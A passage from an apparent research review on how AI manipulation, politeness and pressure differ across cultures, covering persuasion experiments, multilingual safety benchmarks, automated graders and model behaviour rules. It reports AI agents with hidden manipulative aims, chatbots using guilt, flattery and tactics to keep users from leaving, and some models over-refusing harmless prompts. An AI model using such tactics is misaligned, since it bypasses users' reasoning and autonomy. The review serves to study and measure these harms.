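Sakai and colleagues infer that drafts are more disruptive when they clash with the writer's culture. Much of this is simple arithmetic, though, because if people keep nearly all of a draft, their emails will end up close to its style, and those who started furthest away will move the most. The researchers also picked drafts with a strong contrast in style. The clash may be milder in practice, because all three models they used wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese. They also translated the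 Japanese emails into English before counting, so respect expressed only in a verb ending may have been lost from the results. No boss read the emails, so it remains unknown whether a Japanese manager would have found the blunter ones disrespectful.

### One friendly tone for everyone

Many assistants talk to everyone as a cheerful colleague would. Where forms of address mark a person's standing, this can be disrespectful, because the assistant claims a closeness that the user hasn't offered. For example, an assistant that uses casual Javanese with a retired teacher is treating the teacher as a friend or a junior. Added warmth may make the disrespect worse, as it did with the doctor's "sweetheart".

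But treating everyone alike can also show respect. Swedes largely gave up formal address around 1970, partly because they disliked ranking one another, and some now find it cold when a shop assistant addresses them formally. A uniform tone needn't be familiar, either. A Korean-language assistant that used the polite *haeyo* style with every adult wouldn't rank anyone below anyone else and would seldom cause offence.

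The choice of default matters because one error often does more harm than the other. An assistant that is too formal sounds stiff, while one that is too familiar may humiliate someone. Sakai and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why the Japanese employees kept slightly less of the blunt draft than of the deferential one. They suggest that an email with too little deference can damage relations with a Japanese superior, whereas an American who is too deferential loses little. So an assistant that doesn't know its user should probably begin with the form a polite stranger would use, and become more familiar if the user asks it to.

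None of these studies surveyed users on whether they find a uniformly friendly assistant disrespectful, so the size of the problem is unknown. Ordinary politeness scores won't reveal it either, because the classifier that rated Llama 3's replies as polite even when they broke the rules of *taarof* could do the same for a warm message in the wrong form of address.

### The plain command

In English, "Send me your monthly expenses" is disrespectful here mainly because the user has already declined a budget, and the assistant gives the instruction anyway, as if the decision weren't the user's. If the user had asked for a budget, the same sentence would be an instruction for carrying out their own request, like a step in a recipe.

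In Korean, the verb form alone can make a request rude. Most adult strangers would find *Wol jichul-eul bonae* rude even if they had asked for the budget. Changing the verb to *bonae jusipsio* ("please send", in the *hapsyo* style) removes the rudeness, but the user has still given the assistant no reason to ask for the figures. A grader that checks only honorifics would pass this version, and one that checks only for bare commands would flag the harmless English instruction.

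Graders should therefore judge the form of address and the treatment of the user's decision separately. Native speakers have to say which forms they would accept from a stranger providing a service, and their answers for one language don't tell graders what is acceptable in another. In every language, graders can ask whether the assistant overrode the user's decision, but to answer they need to know whether the user's refusal was sincere or made out of politeness before accepting. If the assistant can't tell, it can ask, using a polite form of address, whether the user would still like the budget before it asks for any figures.

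## Whether the same AI influence works equally in different countries

Suppose two users in different countries read the assistant's reminder about what their parents gave up. One calls it manipulative and opens the tea shop anyway, while the other finds it considerate and stays in the salaried job. A survey asking whether the reminder was manipulative would reveal a problem only in the first country, and a study of what users decided would reveal one only in the second. Most of the evidence on pressure, deception and disrespect concerns judgments, but several recent experiments measured how much an AI system changed what people believed or did, and some covered more than one country.

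### Judging a message and acting on it

A message can influence people who suspect nothing. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents, some of which had hidden manipulative aims. At least three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative agent found it helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13 percent of people who talked to one kind of manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 percent with another kind. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8 and 10 percent. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so some people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

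People can also think poorly of a speaker and still do what it wants. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 residents of the EU and the UK talked for three minutes to a chatbot that was collecting for a fictional wildlife charity. People rated the pessimistic versions as less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones, yet offered them slightly more of a virtual €10. The difference in donations fell just short of significance, so it may be due to chance. Across the whole experiment, people who trusted their chatbot more also gave more, even though the more trusted optimistic style didn't raise more money.

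A large effect also does not show that a message was manipulative. If the assistant works out that the rent would exceed the shop's likely income, the user may drop the plan for a good reason. Conversely, an appeal to guilt can be manipulative even if it fails. Akbulut and colleagues therefore treat an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, and any bad decision that results as a further harm.

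### Experiments in Britain, the United States and India

Akbulut and colleagues, whose eight markers were described earlier, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants living in the UK (3,590), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). In each country, they ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the experiments in March.

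Participants first gave an opinion, for example on a proposed law, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then had at least five exchanges with a model that had secret instructions to argue for one side and use manipulative markers. Another third talked to a model that also had a secret goal but had instructions not to invent facts or deceive. The rest read cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus.

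In the policy conversations, an automated grader found at least one marker in 30.3 percent of the replies from the model that had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 percent of the replies from the other model. These are the policy results for the three countries together:

| Outcome | Model told to use markers | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion became much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
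| Opinion changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both models changed more opinions than the cards did. One model used markers more than three times as often as the other, but the two didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes.

The instruction to use markers made a difference on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health. For example, when a model recommended the health supplement that participants had initially liked less, 55 percent changed their preference if the model had that instruction, and 41 percent if it didn't. Akbulut and colleagues counted markers only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether markers caused this gap. They also had no group that talked to a model without a hidden goal. Both models could use ordinary arguments as well as manipulation, and the results don't separate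 the effects of argument from those of manipulation.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. The resistance may have prompted the appeals to guilt, since a model may try guilt when someone isn't giving way. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct these correlations for the number they tested. The frequency of markers varied with the listener. When another language model played the participant, the grader found markers in 64.5 and 22.3 percent of replies.

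Participants hardly noticed a difference between the two models. In the policy experiments, they rated the models 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5 for helpfulness. They rated the model instructed to use markers slightly lower for giving a balanced view (3.50 against 3.70) and for putting the user's interests first (3.50 against 3.64). Nobody asked them whether the model was manipulative, but these last two questions come fairly close.

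### Different outcomes or different effects

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not hold in another. Of their 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, 22 showed significant differences. The UK and the US were more alike. Seven of the 12 comparisons between them in the appendix were not significant, although the main text reports nine out of 14. Indian participants were more willing to act in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them came to hold their opinions much more strongly.

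These comparisons combine the people who talked to a model with those who only read cards. They can't show whether the AI had a larger effect in one country than in another, as three invented countries illustrate. In each, a third of the participants read cards and the rest talk to an AI:

| Country | Sign after reading cards | Sign after talking to the AI | All participants who sign |
|---|---|---|---|
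| A | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| C | 37% | 67% | 57% |

People in B sign far more often overall than people in A, but the AI raises the signing rate by 10 percentage points in both places. B and C have the same overall signing rate, yet the AI's effect is three times as large in C. Someone who compared only the last column would wrongly conclude that the AI's effect differs between A and B but is the same in B and C.

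Testing whether the AI works better in India than in Britain requires subtracting the result for the cards from the result for the AI in each country, then comparing the two differences. The appendices report results for each condition with the countries combined and for each country with the conditions combined, but not for each condition within each country. Akbulut and colleagues intend to publish their data, so others may be able to do the calculation.

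Even that might not settle the question, because each country had between about 800 and 1,400 participants per topic. By a rough calculation, the AI's effect on petition signing would have to differ by about 12 percentage points between India and Britain for an experiment of this size to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The average effect across all three countries was only about 6 points.

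Participants in different countries also discussed different topics. Indians considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while Britons considered private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. Someone may sign a petition about wages more readily than one about trains, regardless of who argues for it. The investment funds also had different returns, and Indians read in the instructions that they could lose "part or all" of their stake, while the others read that they could lose half.

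The health experiments used the same supplements in every country, and India still differed from both other countries on every outcome, so the choice of topics can't explain all the differences. But the participants were crowdworkers, and different people collected the data in India than in the other two countries. The samples may have differed in income, education or experience with such tasks. Giving up a bonus in rupees may also be a bigger or smaller sacrifice than giving up one in pounds. Measurement invariance is a problem for the opinion scores too, because an opinion counted as much stronger only if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. If people in one country avoid extreme answers, fewer of them will meet that standard.

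It is also unclear whether the experiments compared languages. The paper doesn't specify the language of the Indian conversations, and it prints the Indian materials in English. If the Indian participants talked to the model in English, the results are about English-speaking crowdworkers, and users who write in Hindi or Tamil might respond differently.

University professors who study manipulation and related subjects labelled the clear examples, and the grader matched their labels on about 95 percent of them. On harder examples, it matched human labels only 57 percent of the time. When experts labelled a few of the harder examples, their agreement was 0.15 with the grader and slightly below zero with laypeople, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance. The paper doesn't say where the experts or the other labellers came from. The paper's marker counts therefore reflect one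 reading of the replies, which Indian, British and American participants might not have shared.

### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment on humanlike chatbot design in several countries, with each participant using their own language. Many researchers fear that humanlike design will make people trust chatbots too much and become easier to persuade.

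In a preliminary study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. On a scale from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (humanlike), they rated it an average of 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. People in the first group of countries may give higher ratings in general. Answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. Given a scale for consciousness, 75 percent of participants rated the chatbot as conscious. When they explained in their own words why it seemed human or not, they talked about the flow of the conversation and the speed of the replies, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness.

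The experiment involved 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied the chatbot's design, which could include a human name, an informal tone, emojis and uneven response times. They also varied its sociability, meaning warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions. Participants said how much they trusted the chatbot and then played a game for money. They could send it up to 100 points, which tripled on the way, and the chatbot decided how many to return.

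People found the most humanlike version more human than the plainest one and sent it more messages, but they didn't entrust more points to it. The average difference in points was practically zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out anything but a small effect.

The country results were less uniform. Humanlike features increased the trust Brazilians reported. Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with the humanlike design but without the extra sociability. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues infer that the same design can build trust in one culture and damage it in another.

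This may be true, but the evidence is limited. Only about 100 people in each country used each version. The researchers made 108 estimates, covering six outcomes, three versions and six countries. About five of these would be statistically significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. A significant effect in Brazil and a non-significant one in Egypt also wouldn't show that the two countries differ without a direct test of the difference. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory and say that these results don't support definite conclusions about any one country.

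They suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a humanlike machine seems inauthentic because they are familiar with such machines. The informal tone could also be responsible. Japanese speakers change their verb forms when they speak informally, so an instruction to be casual may have produced a more presumptuous chatbot in Japanese than in Portuguese. Even the most humanlike version didn't seem significantly more human to Japanese participants, which makes it less likely that humanness put them off. If manners were the cause, the same instruction made the chatbot behave differently in the two languages, and the result wouldn't show that the same behavior affects the two groups differently.

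### An American or a Chinese label

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) kept the audience the same and varied the model's supposed origin. They told some of their 403 American participants that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and the others to ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Over three rounds, the model argued against each participant's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

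Before the debate, participants had less confidence in the good intentions and integrity of the "Chinese" model, although they thought it just as competent. Afterwards, both groups had moved towards the model's position, by about 10 points out of 100 on average. The label made no significant difference to this shift, and the researchers could rule out all but a small effect. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages that participants wrote disparaged the AI or its origin. The study had no comparison group that skipped the debate, so some of the shift may have other causes, but those should have affected both groups equally.

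Niker and colleagues found that Americans consider an influence more manipulative when it comes from someone who doesn't share their outlook. The label experiment suggests that this wariness may do little to protect people once the conversation starts. Its participants were all American, so it doesn't show that an AI system is equally persuasive everywhere. Akbulut and colleagues mention experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting facts and evidence, so at least some AI influence works in more than one country.

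### Markers, judgments and effects

How often markers of manipulation appear, whether people judge a message manipulative, and how it affects them need to be measured separately. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) measured frequency. In the study, a GPT model played a person chatting with companion apps and ended each chat with a prepared goodbye. Coders sorted the manipulative replies among the 1,200 collected into six tactics, such as carrying on as though the user hadn't said goodbye. This count can't show whether users in Mexico mind these tactics or whether users in Korea stay longer because of them.

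Judgments can differ even between countries that share a language. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Americans judged the impact of persuasive political messages less favourably when AI delivered them than when people did. Among the British, this difference wasn't significant. The study asked people to evaluate such outreach, so its results don't show whose votes it would change.

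*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no significant correlation between how much AI conversations changed people's attitudes and how much they changed behaviour such as signing a petition. In one of its studies, which compared eight persuasion strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, people in a country where AI easily changes minds may not be as easily moved to act, and the Indian results show a similar split between opinions and actions. Newer models have replaced both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o, so the sizes of all these effects may have changed.

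A judgment of manipulation can transfer between countries even if the influence works better in one of them. Suppose an assistant falsely tells users that their employer is about to dismiss anyone who resigns late, and this frightens 60 percent of users in one country and 20 percent in another into staying. The second group may have stronger employment laws or more experience with such tricks. The lie is the same attempt to deceive in both countries, though it does more damage in the first. Equal effects wouldn't prove that a judgment transfers, because a reminder about parents could keep the same number of people in their jobs in two countries by giving some of them a reason to stay and making others feel too guilty to leave.

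## Testing models for manipulation in many languages

Developers can't run a study with hundreds of raters in every language each time they release a model, so they rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a method for scoring the replies. Many multilingual benchmarks test whether a model will produce dangerous or offensive content, but very few test whether it manipulates the person it is talking to. Anyone building a multilingual manipulation benchmark can learn from the problems with the dangerous-content and offensive-content benchmarks.

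### From prompts to a score

Testers write prompts, such as conversations in which a user declines an offer from the assistant, and the model replies to each one. People or automated graders label every reply, and the testers combine the labels into a score, such as the percentage of manipulative replies.

Differences in pragmatics can distort the result at every stage of testing, starting with the translation of the prompt. If a prompt ends with the user saying "No, thank you, I'm fine," a literal translation will sound like a ritual refusal in some languages, so the model will be responding to a different situation.

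A model may not reply in the language being tested. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in ten languages. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42 percent entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score is weak evidence of how it behaves in Cantonese.

Graders can then miss conduct that takes an unfamiliar form, and an average over languages can hide a poor score in one of them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier tests of harmlessness in ten languages. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali. Averages can also put models in the wrong order. An early version of ChatGPT averaged higher than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but scored lower in its worst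 language (62.6 against 70.1).

### Translated, adapted and native items

Testers can get items for a new language by translating English items, adapting them, or asking native speakers to write new items or collect real ones. Adapting an item means translating it and also changing names, institutions and customs until it reads as if a local person had written it.

A translator of the tea-shop conversation would keep the shop and the reminder about the parents. Someone adapting it might choose a different business and reword the refusal so that local readers take it as final. A native writer might drop the parents and have the assistant say, "Of course, you know best", if that is how people in the community make one another feel guilty.

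*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 45,000 items in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Thai and Malay, and it uses all three kinds of item. When a language model only translated the items, 71 percent of the sampled Bengali items and 36 percent of the sampled Malay items contained errors. When a model also criticised and revised the translations in light of the test's purpose, the error rates fell to 12 percent for Bengali and 3 percent for Malay.

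Reviewers of the adapted items were allowed to make an item more harmful than the original, but never less. This rule keeps the test from becoming too easy, but a model may then do worse in Malay than in English partly because the Malay items are more harmful. In a test of manipulation, the person adapting a message would also have to keep its pressure constant. That requires knowing what counts as pressure in the other language, which is one of the things the test should establish.

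Some of the native items in LinguaSafe came from web forums and social media. Ning and colleagues used two classifiers to pick out the harmful ones, and one of these was Llama Guard. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers of this type learn mostly from English data. The filter may therefore have removed text that only local readers would recognise as harmful, and such text is the main reason for collecting native items.

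In *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) compared translation with adaptation. They took 500 English items for each of four languages and made two versions of each item. One was a plain translation, and the other replaced the people, places and circumstances with local ones drawn from news, laws and online discussions. They gave both versions to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each reply broke the rules and to rate the items from 0 to 3 for cultural depth, meaning how far they reflect circumstances specific to the country.

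| Language | Failure rate, translated | Failure rate, adapted | Cultural depth, translated | Cultural depth, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 0.04 | 1.74 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 0.07 | 1.40 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 0.15 | 2.51 |

Every model failed more often on the adapted items in every language, by 9.3 percentage points on average. The adapted items were also more plausible. On a scale from 0 to 5, plausibility rose from 2.84 to 4.37 in Japanese and from 4.49 to 4.88 in Khmer.

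Choi and colleagues conclude that translated tests underestimate the risk. They are probably right, but greater realism may not fully explain the higher failure rates on adapted items. Japanese items gained the most plausibility, yet the failure rate rose least in Japanese. It rose most in Thai, where the items gained the least cultural depth. Four languages are too few to settle the matter, but other differences between the versions could have contributed. For example, experts reviewed the adapted items for naturalness, but Choi and colleagues mention no such review of the translations. GPT-4.1 may also have judged replies about local matters more strictly. Adaptation didn't always raise the failure rate, which fell by 15.5 points for false and misleading information in Korean.

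Having native speakers write the test items avoids many of these problems, but it is slow and has its own biases. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a Bengali benchmark for which 30 speakers wrote 3,000 items, including some about etiquette during power cuts that would not have appeared in a translated English test. It also describes an Arabic benchmark with 110 contributors from eight countries. About two-thirds of them were from Egypt, so some items may be unfamiliar to Arabic speakers elsewhere, such as in Morocco.

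### What the existing tests cover

Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on the safety of language models from 2020 to 2024. English was the subject almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language, and half of the papers that dealt only with English did not name the language. Krasnodębska and colleagues found 111 languages in 43 later and overlapping studies. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets and French in 19, but Tagalog and Burmese appeared in only one each.

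Mustafa and Wu examined 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. Eight consist entirely of native items, two entirely of translations and two entirely of synthetic text. The other 25 are mixtures, in which the share of native items can be small. For example, machine translations from English make up 77 percent of PolyGuard, a collection of 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages. Ning and colleagues don't report how many of LinguaSafe's items are native, so there is no reliable total.

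These tests include almost nothing about manipulation of the user. Krasnodębska and colleagues merged the categories from the studies they reviewed into a list of 17. It has a heading for "Misinformation & Manipulation", but the two categories under it are made-up facts and disinformation. "Deception & Fraud" refers to scams. A model would fail such a test if it helped a user write a fraudulent e-mail, but it could pass even if it made its own user feel guilty for ending a conversation, because it would have produced nothing illegal, false or offensive. The 12 categories Choi and colleagues used have the same gap.

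DarkBench (2025), the best-known test of a chatbot's own conduct, is an English benchmark for manipulative design, such as flattery and attempts to keep users engaged. None of the 37 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review is a version of it in another language. Translating it would be easy, but its labels might not be valid in the new language. In a culture where a good host protests when a guest gets up to leave, "Going already?" may be ordinary courtesy, but a grader using the English criteria could count it as an attempt to keep the user talking.

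*CultureManip* tests whether models can recognise manipulation in film dialogues in four languages, but not whether the models manipulate anyone. Related tests of sycophancy cover up to 38 languages, so flattery and polite agreement are much better covered than pressure.

Many benchmarks also don't check for false alarms. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured how often a system rejects harmless content, and seven did not address it. A benchmark without this check can make an overcautious model look safe. In LinguaSafe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had lower vulnerability scores in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it was also more likely to treat harmless prompts in those languages as dangerous. Manipulation benchmarks need harmless items even more, because many markers of manipulation are also ordinary courtesies.

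### Automated graders

An automated grader receives a model's reply along with instructions, such as a definition of manipulation and a few labelled examples. It returns a label or a score, often with an explanation. Automated grading is fast and cheap, so 26 of the 42 evaluations that Krasnodębska and colleagues classified used only automated methods. Four used only people.

Researchers have checked LLM graders mostly in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mentioned LLM graders. Only 33 used them to evaluate multilingual work or work in languages with little training data. In these 33 papers, researchers tended to trust the graders too much, and most relied on a single one.

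This trust is often misplaced. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu, who tested five graders in 25 languages. They measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater. The average was only about 0.3. Consistency was even lower for languages with little data, including for graders with multilingual training.

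An obvious remedy is to grade a reply in several languages and take a majority vote. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that this was unreliable and did substantially worse than an ordinary grader on two tests. The paper's own method, which trains a grader to reconcile its verdicts in different languages, improved accuracy and consistency. But those two tests covered common-sense reasoning and pronoun reference, where the right answer should be the same in every language. The right verdict on a repeated offer may differ between English and Persian. If it does, a grader that judged the offer manipulative in both languages would be consistent but wrong in one of them.

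The quality of training data may matter as well as the amount. Mustafa and Wu describe a hate-speech detection competition in which the best system did slightly better in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, than in English. The organisers attributed this partly to the quality of the Bodo data, on which annotators had agreed much more than on the English data. If the same is true of manipulation, a small set of carefully labelled examples could be more useful than a large translated set.

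### Joint tests by government institutes

The test by Vij and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of human and automated labels across languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led this joint exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The institutes translated more than 6,000 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered them, and a third model graded the replies. People then checked the grader's labels.

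The models' safeguards were usually weaker outside English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The grader and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9 percent of labels in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on 5 percent or less. Japanese has far more training data than Kiswahili or Malay, so a shortage of data alone can't explain this pattern.

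In Farsi, part of the trouble came from how refusals were phrased. English refusals often began with "I cannot", while Farsi ones tended to begin with an explanation, and some never stated the refusal outright. The grader missed refusals unless they came at the start. The annotator suggested that the models had learned the custom of avoiding a blunt no. A grader that misses indirect refusals could easily also miss indirect reproaches.

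The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The grader often passed these replies because of the warning. Manipulative messages can have the same structure. For example, "It's entirely your decision, and I'm sure your parents will get over it" begins by respecting the user's choice and then pressures them.

The human labels had weaknesses too. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had one. The Cantonese annotator applied the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations no longer did. A later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two graders instead of one and translated their instructions into the language of each task. It covered leaks of sensitive information,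 fraud and cybersecurity, so there are still no published results on how the network's graders judge manipulation.

### Equal scores with different errors

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 of a model's replies in English and 1,000 in another language, B. Careful native speakers would say that 200 replies in each language put unfair pressure on the user. The developer's grader, which uses English markers, flags 180 of those 200 replies in English and mistakenly flags 20 harmless ones.

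Speakers of B repeat offers out of courtesy. When they want to press someone, they mostly use veiled reproaches, which contain none of the English markers. The grader's results in B are:

| Type of reply in B | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure through a veiled reproach | 130 | 10 |
| Pressure in a form also common in English | 70 | 70 |
| Courteous repeated offer | 160 | 120 |
| Other harmless reply | 640 | 0 |
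| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

The grader flags 200 replies in each language, so the developer reports that the model is manipulative 20 percent of the time in both. This happens to be correct, but the errors are very different:

| | English | B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 20% | 20% |
| False alarms | 20 | 120 |
| Misses | 20 | 120 |
| Flagged replies that really are pressure | 90% | 40% |
| Kappa between grader and native speakers | 0.88 | 0.25 |

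If the developer acts on the score by training the model to stop repeating offers in B, the 120 false alarms disappear and the score falls from 20 to 8 percent. But users still get all 200 replies that put pressure on them, and the model becomes less polite.

Checking the flagged replies would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses. To find those, native speakers also have to read some replies that the grader passed. The developer can then correct the score:

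p = f × a + (1 − f) × m

Here p is the true rate of pressure, f is the share of replies the grader flags, a is the share of flagged replies that native speakers confirm, and m is the share of unflagged replies in which they find pressure. In B, f is 0.2, a is 0.4 and m is 120 / 800, or 0.15, so p is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. After the misguided training, f would be 0.08, a would be 1 and m would be 120 / 920, or about 0.13. The corrected rate would still be 20 percent, so the developer would see that nothing had improved.

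### A protocol and its costs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, concerns weapons and cyberattacks, but much of its advice applies to manipulation. It recommends validating graders separately for each language and reporting results by language, along with how much the raters disagreed. Since nobody can test thousands of languages thoroughly, it also suggests sorting languages into tiers, with full tests for some and a minimum standard for the rest.

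A full test of one language could go as follows:

1. The developer writes 200 common scenarios, once for all languages. Each gives the assistant an occasion to press, flatter or mislead a user, such as a declined offer, a goodbye or a weak business plan.
2. Native speakers adapt the scenarios and note whether local readers would take each refusal as final.
3. Other native speakers write 100 local scenarios, starting from conduct that people around them complain about.
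4. The model answers all 300 scenarios four times. The developer checks that the 1,200 replies are in the right language, and an automated grader labels them.
5. Five native speakers label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. They record what the assistant is doing and whether it is acceptable.
6. The developer reports the corrected rate, the false alarms and the misses, and keeps the common and local scenarios separate.

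If the grader did as badly as it did in language B, a sample of this size would estimate the corrected rate to within about 4 percentage points. If the grader flagged fewer than 200 replies, the native speakers would label all of them.

Most of the cost is people's time. Adapting a scenario might take 15 minutes and writing one half an hour, so each of the two sets would take 50 hours. At two minutes per label, the 2,000 labels would take about 67 hours. Training the labellers and discussing hard cases might take another 33, bringing the total to 200 hours. Mustafa and Wu report that professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour for adapting the items of a benchmark in 28 languages. At those rates, a full test would cost between $3,800 and $10,800 per language, or $38,000 to $108,000 for ten, plus computing and the developer's own staff. This is little for a large company but a lot for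 a university group. Finding qualified people can be harder than paying them. An African hate-speech benchmark in 15 languages needed more than 20 institutions.

Using the same test in every language, with machine translation and a single grader, costs almost nothing by comparison. A developer can run it in a hundred languages before every release, including small languages, most of which would otherwise have no test. It will catch failures as obvious as Vicuna's in Bengali, and it is reasonably good at detecting conduct that is wrong largely regardless of local manners, such as inventing a deadline.

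Local tests can find forms of pressure that the common test omits. The developer can use these findings to decide what the grader should look for and to improve the common test before its next run. Scores on local tests are hard to compare across languages, however, because the scenarios differ. If a model fails 12 percent of the local scenarios in Korean and 8 percent in Tamil, the Korean writers may have written harder ones. The common test is better for comparing languages, once native speakers have corrected the grader's errors.

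A developer that can afford only a few full tests could run a pilot to choose the languages. In each candidate language, five native speakers would label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged replies from the common test. The developer would then run the full tests in the languages where the speakers overruled the grader most often. Each language in the pilot would need about eight hours of labelling, which would cost roughly $160 to $450 at the same rates.

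## One set of behaviour rules for models used worldwide, or several

Suppose tests show that Korean speakers find a model's repeated offers pushy, while Persian speakers find them polite. The developer still has to decide what the model should do in each language, and whether one rule can cover both. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models, and the European Union has banned some kinds of manipulation.

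### What the current rules prohibit

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, the company promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found these commitments unchanged in the version released on 29 October 2026.

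The Spec ranks its instructions by authority. Guidelines rank lowest, and a model may set them aside when the context calls for it. For example, it may swear if a user asks for a realistic pirate. Adapting ChatGPT to a country may override guidelines, but it may override higher-ranked instructions only if the law requires it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that localisation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. A localised assistant could phrase its praise of the tea shop differently, but it would still have to mention the missing rent, even if local manners discourage criticism. Companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models don't have to accept this limit on localisation, but the ban on manipulation applies to them too.

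The 2026 version gives social norms a larger role. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, describes new principles on social norms and on helping users understand and decide for themselves. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences. Following social norms can conflict with helping users decide for themselves. Where young people are expected to defer to their elders, for example, a model can't always do both for a young user.

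Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its model Claude should think and behave, Anthropic generally prefers good values to strict rules, by which it doesn't mean a fixed set of "correct" values. It accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable. It sees a stronger case for clear rules where mistakes would be very serious, or where flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

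The constitution also contains a rough test for manipulation, which *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes. Influence is suspect if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to find out about it. This test allows for differences in custom without mentioning them. A Persian guest wouldn't be upset to learn that the host's first two offers were a formality, because the guest already knew. A user who finds out that an app mentioned their parents because doing so stops people from leaving will probably be angry in any country. The test works less well for open pressure, as with the father who tells his daughter he will be sick with fear, because there is nothing left to disclose.

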